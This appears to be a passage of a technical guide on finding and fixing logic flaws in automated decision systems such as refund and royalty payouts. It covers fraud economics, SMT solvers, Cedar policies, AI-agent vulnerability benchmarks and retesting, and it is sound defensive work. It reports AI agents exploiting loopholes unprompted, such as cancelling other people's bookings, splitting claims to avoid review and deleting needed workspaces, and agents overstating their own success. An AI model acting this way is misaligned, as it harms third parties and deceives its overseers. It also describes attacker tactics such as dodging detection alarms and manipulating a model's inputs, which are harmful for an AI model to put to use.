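Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and had automated accounts play them billions of times. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. Streaming services could pay the wrong person even when they calculated each royalty correctly. According to Fortune (2024), these services pay royalties from a shared pool, so every payment to Smith left less for other musicians.

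In an email to himself, quoted in the indictment and reported by the music-business site CMU (2024), Smith set out the arithmetic. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 bots, and each bot played about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

At half a cent per play, this came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith spread the plays over tens of thousands of songs to avoid setting off alarms. With 20,000 songs, for example, each would get about 33 plays a day. A per-song limit misses this, just as the refund shop's $200 per-claim limit misses a $600 claim split into three.

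A limit on plays per account would have worked better at first. An account that plays 636 songs in a day has only 2 minutes and 16 seconds for each, even with no time for sleep. But *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that Smith later ran up to 10,000 accounts at a time. With that many accounts, each needs only 66 plays a day to reach the same total, which is normal for someone who plays music all afternoon. The tester should therefore also total the plays for each person who gets paid, since it is harder to add payees than songs or listeners.

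A tester should trigger an abuse warning on purpose and check whether it stops the next payment. A distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, but the royalties continued for years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026).

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On 6 October, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, as reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

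### Find the smallest group that breaks an invariant

Suppose the refund shop automatically stops selling a product when at least 5% of a week's buyers report that it arrived broken. A competitor could place orders and file false reports to get a popular mug withdrawn. The owner sets the invariant that a group making up less than 10% of a product's buyers must never be able to get a sound product withdrawn.

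The tester can check this by simulating attackers who control a growing share of the buyers:

1. Use past orders and complaints to simulate a week of honest buyers.
2. Add one buyer whom the attacker controls.
3. Search for the behaviour that does the most damage, varying what the attacker's buyers report and when.
4. Repeat the run many times with different honest behaviour.
5. If the invariant holds, add another attacker and search again.

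The smallest share that breaks the invariant is

α\* = min {α : some strategy available to a share α of participants breaks the invariant}

For the mug, the tester can calculate the answer directly. Suppose 1,000 honest buyers include 20 who report damage, and *k* false buyers all do the same. The shop withdraws the mug when

(20 + *k*) / (1,000 + *k*) ≥ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 32, or 3.1% of all buyers, so the invariant fails. In a week when 28 honest buyers report damage, 24 fake buyers are enough, or 2.3%. Such a week occurs by chance about one time in 20, and an attacker can wait for it. The tester should therefore report the share of fake buyers needed in a bad week as well as in an average one.

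The attack may also cost very little, because the shop refunds the $576 spent on the 32 mugs if its model accepts the photos. If a person had to inspect several of the returned mugs before the shop withdrew the product, the attacker would have to supply broken ones. This rule would also keep a dangerous product on sale for longer, so the owner might exempt reports of injury.

The search should start with one participant rather than 1% of the population. I-SIG failed because of one false car among more than 100 real ones, and a single trader could move Timber Hill's prices. In a population of a million, a test that began at 1% would skip every group of fewer than 10,000.

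The share is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is when one person can open thousands of accounts. The tester needs to estimate how much the accounts cost and how much the attacker earns from them.

### Calculate whether the attack pays

An attacker's expected profit is roughly

profit = *gn* − *am* − *e* − *qF*

Here *g* is the gain per act and *n* is the number of acts that pay. The attacker runs *m* accounts at a cost of *a* each and spends *e* on everything else, including labour. The last term is the expected penalty, the chance *q* of getting caught multiplied by the penalty *F*.

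Smith's email supplies the first term for one year: 661,440 × 365 plays at $0.005 each, or $1,207,128. The other numbers here are assumptions. Let each of the 1,040 accounts cost $180 a year, let other expenses come to $100,000, and let the attacker face a 5% chance each year of a $2 million penalty. Then

profit = $1,207,128 − $187,200 − $100,000 − $100,000 = $819,928

The assumed cost of accounts is 16% of the income. According to Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog 'defrauds' streaming services of $10 million*, prosecutors said Smith put about $1.3 million into the debit cards that paid for his accounts. If they were right, the real proportion was close to 16%.

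A service can change several of these terms:

| Defence | Term | Yearly profit with 1,040 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $820,000 |
| Pay for at most 200 plays per account per day | *n* | −$8,000 |
| Use identity checks that raise the attacker's cost per account to $900 | *a* | $71,000 |
| Raise the yearly chance of a penalty from 5% to 40% | *q* | $120,000 |

The limit of 200 plays looks like the best defence only because the table keeps the number of accounts fixed. Each account still brings in $365 a year and costs $180, so with 10,000 accounts and the same other costs, the attacker makes $1.65 million. To make every account lose money, the service would have to stop paying after 98 plays a day per account, which would also reduce what honest musicians earn from their most devoted listeners.

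The service could avoid this problem by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played. An account that cost $180 could then never generate more than $180 in royalties, and adding accounts would only add to the loss. This rule wouldn't stop an attacker who used stolen accounts, for which *a* is close to zero, and it would change how much many honest musicians earn.

Taking back the proceeds isn't enough to deter such fraud. Smith's forfeiture equals the royalties that Novaknown says he collected. If an attacker risked only that and might not be caught, the attack could still be worthwhile on average. A prison sentence adds to *F*, though its dollar value is hard to estimate. A service has more control over *n*, which it could have reduced in 2018 by withholding payment as soon as the distributor raised the alarm.

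The formula fits attackers who want money. Someone who jams an intersection to keep customers away from a competitor gains nothing per car, so the tester should compare the attack's cost with the damage it does.

### When simulated attackers mislead

Simulating single moments of traffic can understate or overstate an attack's effect. When Chen and colleagues tested the false queue this way, their practical attack raised delay by about 35%. Over a full hour it raised delay by as much as 193%, because the effects built up. Another attack extended green lights by a few seconds or turned signals green when no car needed them. It raised delay by 9.3% in single moments but only 4.8% over an hour, because the traffic changed before the false message took effect.

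Attackers also change their methods after a defence appears. Suppose a music service simulates bots that play one song all day, then adds an alarm for songs with a sudden rise in plays. The alarm would stop the simulated bots but miss Smith's method of spreading plays over thousands of songs. The tester therefore has to repeat the search after each change, with simulated attackers that adapt to the new defence. In the I-SIG study, the false queue emerged as the main threat when the search was repeated after longer planning had weakened the late-car attack.

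Honest people adapt too, so drivers may avoid a jammed road and other investors may trade against a suspicious price. A simulation can exaggerate the harm if it leaves this out, or hide the harm if it assumes everyone notices at once. In the Timber Hill case, expert witnesses told the court that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand it, but the judges thought this took a trained observer.

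People can find strategies that a tester never programmed. One way to find these is to give a few colleagues a test copy of the system, a fixed budget for accounts and a share of any simulated profit. If the colleagues can't break the invariant, a richer or more patient group still might.

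## Search for flaws with solvers and AI agents

Colleagues with a test copy will try things the tester never thought of, but they eventually lose patience. Solvers and AI agents can search further. A solver examines every input that the written rules allow, including ones a random test would almost never reach. An AI agent explores the running application and may find steps that nobody wrote down.

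### Ask a solver for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To check an invariant, the tester gives the solver the shop's rules together with the opposite of the invariant. Any values it finds describe a request that breaks the invariant. If it returns "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), no such request exists.

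Take the shop's second invariant, that automatic refunds for one order never total more than $200. Let *t* be the total in the shop's records, *g* the amount the customer has actually received, *v* the new claim and *p* the model's answer. Suppose the payment service ignores negative amounts but the shop's code still adds them to *t*. When the shop approves a claim, the new values are

*t*′ = *t* + *v* and *g*′ = *g* + max(*v*, 0)

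The tester assumes that the records are correct and within the limit before the claim, so *g* = *t* and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 200. The solver then looks for an approved claim after which *g*′ ≠ *t*′ or *g*′ > 200.

| Rule for automatic payment | Possible answer from the solver | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| *p* ≥ 0.80 and *v* ≤ 200 | *t* = 200, *v* = 200: the customer now has $400 | Replace *v* ≤ 200 with *t* + *v* ≤ 200 |
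| *p* ≥ 0.80 and *t* + *v* ≤ 200 | *t* = 200, *v* = −200: the records show $0, but the customer has $200 | Add *v* > 0 |
| *p* ≥ 0.80, *v* > 0 and *t* + *v* ≤ 200 | UNSAT | None |

The second counterexample breaks no limit yet, but the next $200 claim would bring the customer's total to $400.

The final UNSAT covers every amount and any number of claims. A new order starts with *g* = *t* = 0, and no single claim can move the shop from a permitted state to a forbidden one, so no sequence of claims can either. This proof by induction covers more than stateful property-based testing, which checks only the sequences it runs.

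Such proofs can raise false alarms. If the tester leaves out *g* = *t* and asks only whether *g* can exceed 200, the solver may return *g* = 200, *t* = 0 and *v* = 200, even for the corrected rule. The corrected shop can never reach that state, but the solver excludes it only after the tester adds the missing condition.

The proof also assumes that the shop handles one claim at a time, so the tester still needs the race test.

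### What holds whatever the model answers

The solver could set *p* without regard to whether the claim was genuine, so the $200 limit holds even if an attacker controls every answer the model gives. The tester can confirm this by deleting *p* ≥ 0.80 from the last rule and rerunning the solver, which still returns UNSAT.

The third invariant, which forbids automatic payment without an answer of at least 0.80, does depend on *p*, so the tester has to let *p* take every value the call could produce, including "not a number" and no answer. If the formula allowed only numbers from 0 to 1, the tester could validly prove the invariant even for the shortened rule that pays when the score is "not a number".

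No solver can prove that the shop never pays a false claim. If the tester adds a variable for whether the claim is true, the solver returns a false claim with *p* = 0.95, because the rules don't prevent the model from being wrong. The tester could assume that every false claim scores below 0.80, but the proof would then depend on the model scoring false claims correctly, which is what's in doubt. The tester can still prove a limit on the damage. If the model wrongly approves false claims on 50 orders, the shop loses at most $10,000 in automatic refunds. Only tests of the model can show whether 50 is realistic.

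### Cedar, a policy language built for proofs

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), brings this method into commercial use. Developers write "permit" and "forbid" rules, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can place such rules between an AI agent and the tools it calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, which amounts to letting the solver choose the model's answers.

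A program translates Cedar rules into conditions for a solver. *Cedar* (2024) describes this translation as sound, complete and decidable, which means that the solver's proofs and counterexamples are true of the rules themselves and that the solver can in principle always reach an answer. Few languages allow this, but Cedar does because its designers restricted what a rule can express, for example by leaving out loops.

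AWS gives examples of faulty rules that its analysis catches. One permits refunds only for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", which nobody can be. Another permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. In a third example, one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100 but another forbids those below $500, so these customers get no refunds at all.

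The analysis also compares old and new versions of the rules. In one example, an exception blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition goods, and a developer changes it to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 items now gets a discount that the old rule refused, so the analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition looks stricter.

These checks can't show whether a rule matches what its owner meant. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule permits only amounts below $500. The rule is neither contradictory nor always true, so a search for those faults would miss the mistake. A solver would find the difference, a refund of exactly $500, only if someone wrote a second rule with the correct limit and used the solver to compare the two.

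The same gap affects rules written by AI. AWS lets owners describe a policy in English, has a language model draft the Cedar rules, and uses the analysis to find errors in the draft. A draft with the $500 mistake would still pass. AWS reports, without giving figures, that the analysis makes the drafts significantly more accurate.

Cedar's own code needed checking too. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified model of the language written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 in the production code. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs. The team then ran the model and the production code on millions of random inputs and compared the results. This and other random tests exposed 21 more bugs. The refund shop can use the same method by sending random claims to both the solver's rules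 and the running code and investigating any disagreement.

Lean checks each step of a proof, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the proof covers the statement the owner cares about.

Even a correctly enforced policy can allow a request it was meant to block. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose one rule permits small refunds and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If a request for a small refund has no order date, the second rule may cause an error, and Cedar would then allow the refund. Cedar's validator finds such mistakes in advance, but its guarantee applies only to requests that match the declared format. A tester should therefore send requests with missing fields.

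Splitting claims is a bigger problem for the refund shop. A standard Cedar rule checks only the current request, so it can't stop a customer from dividing a claim into smaller ones. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension that can count earlier actions and keep running totals, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so anyone who can open a second session can still split a claim. The shop should take the total from its own refund record instead.

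An attacker can also get around a rule by influencing its inputs. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed-in identity that the model can't change, but the number of items comes from the model's request. An attacker who got the model to report 50 items for an order of five would satisfy the rule, unless the discount tool checked the order itself.

### AI agents and 132 real flaws

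A solver finds violations only of invariants that someone has written, and only in the parts of the system that the formulas describe. An AI agent can search without written invariants or formulas by using the application as a customer would, guessing what the owner forbids, and trying to do it.

Yang and colleagues' AnonVul benchmark (October 2026) measures how well AI agents find business-logic flaws. It contains 132 such flaws that developers of open-source software disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. Graylog, for example, was supposed to let ordinary users create access tokens only for their own accounts. The code checked the requester's permission but issued the token for whichever account the request named, so a user could obtain an administrator's token. The server's reply looked the same as for a legitimate request.

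For each flaw, the researchers wrote down who must not be able to do what, and to whose data. They then hid recorders inside the application to detect successful exploits. The main evidence was a change in stored data for 59 flaws, protected information in a reply for another 59, and some other effect, such as a message to an outside server, for 14. A known exploit had to trigger the recorder in the faulty version but not in the repaired one. The researchers reviewed every run and found no wrong results from the recorders.

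They also removed product names, version numbers and recognisable web addresses, so that an agent couldn't simply remember a published flaw. Each of six systems got one attempt at each flaw with only the running application, and another with the source code as well. Each attempt could last up to 20 minutes and cost up to $5.

| System | Without source code | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
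| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Together, the six systems found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. Twenty of those were found by only one system, so running several different agents is worthwhile.

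When the researchers restored the software's identity for 20 of the flaws, without revealing the flaws themselves, the discovery rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. For the file server Copyparty, it rose from 2 successes in 12 attempts to 12 in 12. But when Kimi K2.6 was told it was testing the code-hosting program Gitea, it pursued old, unrelated Gitea flaws and missed the real one. The lower rate is the better guide for a company's private refund system, since no model has been trained on reports of its flaws.

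### Why the agents failed

The most common cause of failure was that the agent didn't identify the rule the application was supposed to enforce, which happened in 34.6% of the 1,353 failed attempts. In Gitea, for example, a user with read-only access could fetch an unpublished release with a single request. GPT-5.4 reported four other genuine defects in Gitea but didn't infer that this user shouldn't see the release.

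Poor control of the test accounted for another 24.2% of failures, and pursuit of the wrong target for 22.2%. One agent repeatedly sent requests about order numbers it had made up. Another deleted the workspaces it needed for its test, which is a good reason to give agents only a disposable copy of a system.

Agents also judged their own success poorly. MiniMax M2.5 treated a web page containing the words "401 Unauthorized" as proof that it had entered a restricted area. Even Claude Opus 4.8's submitted exploits worked less than half the time.

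The shop's invariants could help with both problems. The tester can give an agent the list and ask it to break one, so the agent doesn't have to guess the rules. Ordinary code can then check whether it succeeded. Yang and colleagues didn't test agents that had such a list, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The tester should also run other agents without the list, to look for invariants missing from it.

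The benchmark may understate what agents can do. It gives no credit for the four other defects GPT-5.4 found, and its limits on time and money are tight. The researchers also tested ten flaws that no system had found, allowing an hour and $50 per attempt. Of 160 attempts, 8 succeeded, finding three of the ten flaws. More time wasn't the main reason, because five of the eight finished within the original limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't in the main test, produced four of them.

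The provider's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so its result doesn't measure its ability. The study also doesn't include any model released since. Defenders who rely on a hosted model may encounter the same refusals when testing their own systems.

Agents may also do worse on AI decision systems, because the benchmark covers only flaws in ordinary software. They did best on access control. Their discovery rate was 11.9 percentage points lower for flaws in workflows and callbacks than for the rest, and no agent found any of the flaws that depended on interpreting context. HA-Jev's unlocked door, where "off" had two opposite meanings, is arguably a flaw of that last kind.

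### How much money agents could take

Financial contracts on a blockchain give a more direct measure of damage. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that an attack on such a contract often causes an instant, irreversible loss. Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day and replay an attack without risking real money.

For *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 past thefts, about a third of which exploited accounting errors. In 200 of these cases, they told AI agents which function was faulty and the type of flaw, then asked for a working attack. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, made $57.4 million in simulated profit at an average cost of $2.39 per case.

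A few huge thefts dominate that total, so the average share of the original thieves' profits that a model recovers is a better measure of its skill. Across the whole collection, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. GPT-5.4 recovered almost the same average share as GPT-5.5 (43.3% against 43.7%) but made only $25.3 million.

No one could collect $57.4 million today by running the same agent, because thieves have already exploited these flaws. The agents also had a hint that a real attacker would lack. When they had to name the faulty function and the type of flaw themselves, the best score was 37.5%. They may also have memorized some of the attacks from public write-ups.

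Still, an agent attacking financial code doesn't have to infer what the owner forbids, the obstacle that stopped so many agents in AnonVul. It can run the attack on a copy and see its balance rise. The same applies to any decision system that pays out money and shows the result quickly. The low discovery rates in AnonVul therefore offer little reassurance to the owner of a refund or cashback system.

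### Loopholes in every kind of rule

The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (CyberScoop, November 2026) that AI will find loopholes in tax codes, financial regulations and every other system of rules. He defines a hack as something "that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers", which also fits most logic flaws.

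Schneier reasons from the fact that nobody can write down every exception to a rule or goal. People fill the gaps with shared context and good faith. If you ask someone to fetch you a coffee, they won't take a stranger's cup. An AI system may not share that context, so it can choose a method that the rules permit but a person would reject. In one of Schneier's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things learned to drive backward, because it had no sensors at the back.

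He distinguishes a person who asks an AI to find loopholes from an AI that uses one while pursuing an ordinary goal. He considers the second more dangerous because nobody may notice. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) cites a case from August in which someone asked an AI agent for a place in a full gym class, and the agent worked out how to cancel other people's bookings.

There is fairly good evidence that agents sometimes exploit loopholes unprompted. The airline agent that upgraded customers so it could change their flights did something similar. AnonVul is only weak evidence against Schneier here, because an agent can exploit a loophole while pursuing its goal without recognising that it has broken a rule. But his claim that any capable AI will find hacks wherever the rules have problems is too strong. The agents in AnonVul missed 69 of 132 known flaws, though stronger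 models with more time would probably miss fewer.

His prediction about tax law is harder to assess. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) accepts that many of the tricks an AI suggests won't work and that lawyers and accountants will have to check them. A tax scheme may wait years for a ruling, but an automatic refund succeeds or fails within seconds, so an AI system can quickly learn from thousands of attempts. Automated decision systems will therefore probably be affected first.

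So a loophole at the refund shop can now be exploited even when the customer is honest. Someone with a genuine $600 claim might tell an assistant to get the money back today. The assistant may split the claim to avoid a review, and the customer may never know.

A tester can look for flaws by giving agents ordinary errands in a test copy of the system, such as getting a quick refund or the lowest price, and putting an obstacle in the way. Ordinary code checks that the invariants still hold after every action. The tester should repeat each errand because agents are inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues reran ten successful attempts, five failed. The tester should also repeat all the tests when a new model comes out, since customers may start using it the same day.

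## Fix the flaw and check that the fix holds

Tests like these can turn up more flaws than a team can repair at once, so the tester has to rank them. Four facts matter most for a logic flaw: who can use it, how often, what each use costs, and whether the owner can undo the damage. If *N* people are likely to use the flaw *k* times a year each, at a loss of *L* per use, and the owner recovers a share *r* of the money, then

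expected yearly loss = *N* × *k* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

Here are two flaws in the refund shop, with invented numbers:

| | Customer keeps cashback after a return | Store till refunds an item a second time |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer, from home | Any customer who can visit a store |
| People likely to use it | 50 | 50 |
| Uses per person per year | 100 | 2 |
| Loss per use | $10 | $60 |
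| Share recovered | None | Half |
| Expected yearly loss | $50,000 | $3,000 |

The cashback flaw costs a sixth as much per use but almost 17 times as much per year. The first two numbers are always guesses, so the ranking of the flaws is more reliable than the totals. An average is also a poor guide when nobody can undo the harm, as when a lock opens for a burglar. A rating table in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of scoring systems, gives irreversible harm to the public the highest rating even if the flaw barely affects the organisation's own work.

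### Why standard severity scores fit poorly

Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. It grades the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. Keeping $10 in cashback slightly damages the integrity of the shop's accounts, and the grade is the same whether customers do it once or 5,000 times. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". If a report gives no details, NVD assumes the worst and scores the flaw 10.0.

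SecurityWeek reported that version 4.0 of CVSS added optional ratings for whether attackers can automate an attack, how well the system recovers, and how much value a single attack reaches. These ratings are close to the facts a tester needs, but they don't change the score, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

OWASP has a separate score for AI agents, called AIVSS. It starts with the CVSS score *B* and increases it according to ten features of the system, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, and *F* is their sum:

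AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*T* depends on whether an exploit exists, and *M* on the protections already in place. With *B* = 5, *F* = 4, *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1, the score is 6.9. None of the ten features measures the loss per use or the number of uses. OWASP also warns that equal steps on the scale don't represent equal financial losses.

The choice of scale can also change the severity rating. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same AI threats with CVSS and with OWASP's general risk rating, which takes the attacker's reward into account. Six threats were critical under OWASP's rating and none under CVSS. A tester whose company requires a CVSS score should therefore report the expected loss beside it.

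### Choose where to make the repair

| Repair | Example in the refund shop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rule outside the model | Code blocks any refund that would exceed the price paid | Works only for rules that code can check |
| Narrow the input | The system takes the price from the order record, not the customer's form | May remove evidence that honest customers need |
| Bind the answer | The system pays only the exact claim that the model scored | Harmless changes can delay a payment |
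| Limit the rate or the total | The system automatically pays at most $200 per order | An attacker can still take amounts below the limit |
| Remove the automation | A person decides every claim of a certain type | Takes staff time and delays customers |

If code can check the rule, it is usually best to enforce it outside the model, because the rule then holds whatever the model answers. Li and colleagues note that a model may correctly judge an operation harmless without confirming that the person requesting it has permission.

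NeuroSploit is an AI system that searches for security weaknesses. According to *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), its decision model can lower the confidence in a finding but can't restore one that a fixed check has rejected. The paper argues that if the model fails, the result is therefore no worse than having no model. This is true of false findings, but the model can also cause the system to withhold a real one.

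The fixed rule needs testing too. Li and colleagues describe Bouncer, an application that approves certain harmless commands without sending them to its model. Its code did not check for a symbol that sends a command's output to a file, so a command that normally only lists files could overwrite the keys that let people log in to the computer.

Removing the automation can also be temporary while developers work on a better repair. The refund shop's reviewers can handle only 400 of the 3,000 daily claims, but the shop could send them just the second and later claims on each order.

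If a repair adds another model, the cost of running that model counts too. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, used Jev to screen requests so that a slower AI reviewer saw only about two-thirds of them. This appeared to cut the cost of review by 23.9%, but the saving was only 4.3% once the cost of running Jev was included.

### A third of the flaws had no effective fix

Li and colleagues also followed what happened to the 1,359 vulnerabilities in their study. Developers began work on 1,089 of them (80.1%).

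| Outcome | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The repair blocked the reported attack | 755 | 55.6% |
| The repair works only with the right configuration | 136 | 10.0% |
| The attack still works after the repair | 198 | 14.6% |
| The developer replied but did no visible repair work | 121 | 8.9% |
| The developer didn't reply | 149 | 11.0% |

The last three rows add up to 468 vulnerabilities (34.4%) without an effective fix. If every operator also got the configuration wrong, the share would be 44.4%. The study covers only about ten weeks, so developers had little time to deal with the latest reports. But "blocked" refers only to the reported attack, and other routes to the same action may still be open.

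A closed report doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed. Developers answered 121 reports without a verified fix and closed 43 of them. In JevTrafficSim, callers could evade a request limit by forging their identifying information. The developer closed the report and moved the remaining work to another one without confirming that the necessary firewall rule was active. In Need2know, a misspelled setting replaces the model with a permissive check. The developer documented the fault but didn't change the code.

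Of the 198 flaws that stayed exploitable, 84 had repairs such as filters for sensitive data, which often covered only some formats or routes. Another common reason flaws stayed exploitable was fear of blocking legitimate work. Applications that use the model as a security control accounted for 90 of the 198.

### When a stricter rule costs more than it saves

The developer of Super-Jev, the claim checker that counts confidence in "not supported" as support, repaired another part of the check but left the faulty threshold alone. The developer wrote that making it stricter without a new benchmark "would trade tonight's false blocks for a new, unmeasured set of them". It was reasonable to ask for a measurement first, but the old threshold also let through an unmeasured number of false claims.

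The refund shop faces the same choice if it raises its threshold for automatic payment above 0.80, which sends more claims to a person. Let φ be the share of these claims that are false, *q* the share of false claims that reviewers catch, and *v* the average amount. Each review costs *c*, and delaying a genuine claim costs *d* in lost business. Then

gain per claim = φ*qv* − *c* − (1 − φ)*d*

Suppose *v* = $60, *q* = 0.8, *c* = $3 and *d* = $1. Suppose also that 1,000 claims arrive each month in each of three score bands, and that the scores are accurate, so about 15% of claims scoring around 0.85 are false.

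| Score | False claims | Fraud stopped | Cost of reviews | Cost of delays | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 150 | $7,200 | $3,000 | $850 | $3,350 |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 80 | $3,840 | $3,000 | $920 | −$80 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 30 | $1,440 | $3,000 | $970 | −$2,530 |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 is worthwhile, but raising it further to 0.95 makes almost no difference. Sending all 3,000 claims to reviewers still gives a total gain of $740, but that total doesn't show the loss in the last row. Reviewing every claim would also use up the reviewers' spare capacity of about 100 claims a day, leaving none for a flood of false claims.

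Review breaks even when

φ = (*c* + *d*) / (*qv* + *d*)

Reviewing $60 claims saves money only if more than 8.2% of them are false. This break-even rate rises to 23.5% for $20 claims and falls to 2.5% for $200 claims, so the shop would do better with a stricter threshold for larger amounts. The calculation leaves out genuine claims that reviewers wrongly refuse, and it assumes that fraudsters don't adapt. If they learn to score above 0.95 and push the share of false claims among $60 claims in that band above 8.2%, reviewing those claims would save money.

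The shop should choose a new threshold using one set of claims and test it on another. Li chose thresholds meant to miss at most 5% of important cases, but about half of them missed more than that on separate data. On tasks with only 100 to 200 important cases, one threshold in 20 missed at least 10% to 17% of them, depending on the task.

Two repairs can be compared fairly only if they delay the same number of genuine requests. In *Poisoned into Action*, the defence that removed untrusted sources and asked the model again allowed 49 correct actions in 60 attacked trials. A plain confidence threshold that delayed as many clean requests allowed 46, without the extra calls to the model. Both defences stopped the only wrong action, but one case is too little evidence to show which is safer.

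### Retest more than the original exploit

Suppose the shop has stopped customers from splitting claims by counting earlier automatic refunds toward the $200 limit. The retest has four parts:

| Part | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Original exploit | Three $200 claims on a $600 order | One automatic payment, and two claims for a person |
| Variants | Six $100 claims, a negative claim, two claims at once, claims on either side of midnight | At most $200 paid automatically |
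| Other paths to payment | The mobile app, a bulk refund tool, the fallback for outages | The same limit |
| Normal use | Last year's genuine claims | No change, except delays the owner has accepted |

The tester should run the exploit on the old version first. If it doesn't work there, its failure on the new version doesn't show that the fix works. The tester's map shows the other paths to payment.

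To check normal use, the tester has to compare results claim by claim. If a repair corrects 15 of 1,000 past decisions but makes 10 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by half a percentage point even though ten customers are worse off. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns AI models that predict how a scene will develop, recommends comparing each test's result before and after a revision, and investigating any new failure before concluding that it is a fault.

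### Changes that reopen a flaw without an error

A repair can stop working when the model changes, even if the new model is better. In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 systems about bags of coloured tokens, where the correct probabilities follow from the counts. Between Jev 1.13 and 1.14, the average error on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.210 to 0.037. A threshold adjusted to suit the old version's errors could be wrong for the new one.

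A hosted model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their questions to nine hosted systems about 11 days later, 6.5% of d1-ultra's threshold decisions changed, compared with 0.2% to 3.1% for the other eight. Two later runs of d1-ultra differed in 4.2% of decisions, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of its change. Every probability was well-formed, so checking only the format would not have revealed the changes.

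Switching to another provider can cause larger changes. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues found that Clef was right 76% of the time with an average confidence of 0.66, while Google's Gemma was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 0.98. If the shop sent every claim with a confidence below 0.90 to a person, it would escalate far fewer claims using Gemma than using Clef, though Gemma was only slightly more accurate.

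A field named "confidence" can mean different things in different models. Li found that this field differed from the probability of the model's top answer by an average of 0.299 in replies from Laya, an open model, and by 0.010 in replies from Jev. A developer who replaced Jev with Laya and kept reading the same field would change the effect of every threshold applied to it.

Editing the question can also reopen a flaw. Replacing "genuine" with "suspicious", for example, reverses what a score of 0.95 means. Li and colleagues call such changes "semantic regressions". Smaller edits also affect accuracy, which varied by 5 to 15 percentage points per task when Li tried four wordings on two samples of cases.

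A manager might lower a threshold to clear a backlog and forget to raise it again. The tester should therefore rerun the tests after any change to the model, question, options or thresholds, and on a schedule if another company hosts the model. The system should store the model's version, the question and the thresholds with each decision so that the tester can trace a change in results to its cause.

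### Check the invariants on live payments

Tests cover only the cases that a person or program generates, so the shop should also check its invariants on real payments. Code can block a payment that would break an invariant, and a separate program can look for violations afterward.

That program needs its own source of facts. *Poisoned into Action* used an evaluator, separate from the code that acted, to read the saved result and compare it with a security rule. For the refund shop, the best source is the payment company's statement. It would expose the negative-claim trick, which lowers the shop's own running total but not the statement's total.

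The faster an attacker can take money, the more often the check should run. At $4,000 an hour, a daily check could allow a loss of $96,000 before anyone notices, compared with $4,000 for an hourly check. The alarm should also pause automatic payments on the affected path, so that losses stop even if nobody responds to it. It should not pause every refund, because an attacker could then shut down the whole service by breaking one invariant.

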